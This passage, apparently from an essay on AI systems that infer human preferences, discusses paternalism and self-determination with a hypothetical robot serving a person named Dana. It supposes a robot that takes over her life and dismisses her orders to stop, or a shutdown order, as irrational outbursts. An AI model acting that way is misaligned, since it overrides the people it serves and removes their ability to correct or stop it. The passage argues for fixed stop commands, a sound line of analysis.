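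Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine overrides someone's goals if it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour serves those goals badly. Manipulative advertising is a mild example, especially if the advertiser then takes the sales as proof that people like the product. But by this definition, a machine that does nothing about Dana's temper also overrides her goals, because it could have made her more rational. The definition has no neutral baseline, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it does not yet capture self-determination.

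One remedy is to count control over her own life among the things Dana wants. If losing that control would reduce what she could get by 20%, the robot would achieve only 80% by taking over, and should leave her in charge. But it would have to infer the 20% from her behaviour, with the same difficulties as before. If it wrongly estimated the loss at 5%, it would take over.

Horter and colleagues recognise that their method risks paternalism. They defend it by saying that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is convincing for the question about Linda, but weaker where psychologists such as Gigerenzer and his opponents disagree about whether a rule of thumb is a mistake at all.

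The danger is greatest when the machine diagnoses people's objections to it as irrational. If Dana tells the robot to stop managing her life, it could blame her temper, and if she shouts, it could treat the shouting as confirmation. Her behaviour can't prove the robot wrong, because it fits both a sincere wish and an outburst. A more powerful machine could dismiss an order to shut down as panic in the same way.

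Designers can avoid this by giving some orders a fixed effect that doesn't depend on what the machine infers. The robot could always stop when Dana tells it to, whatever her mood. This rule would sometimes do harm, for instance if she panicked and told the robot to stop while it was carrying her out of a fire. But in most situations Dana could restart the robot once she had calmed down, whereas if it wrongly ignored her, she might not get another chance to stop it.
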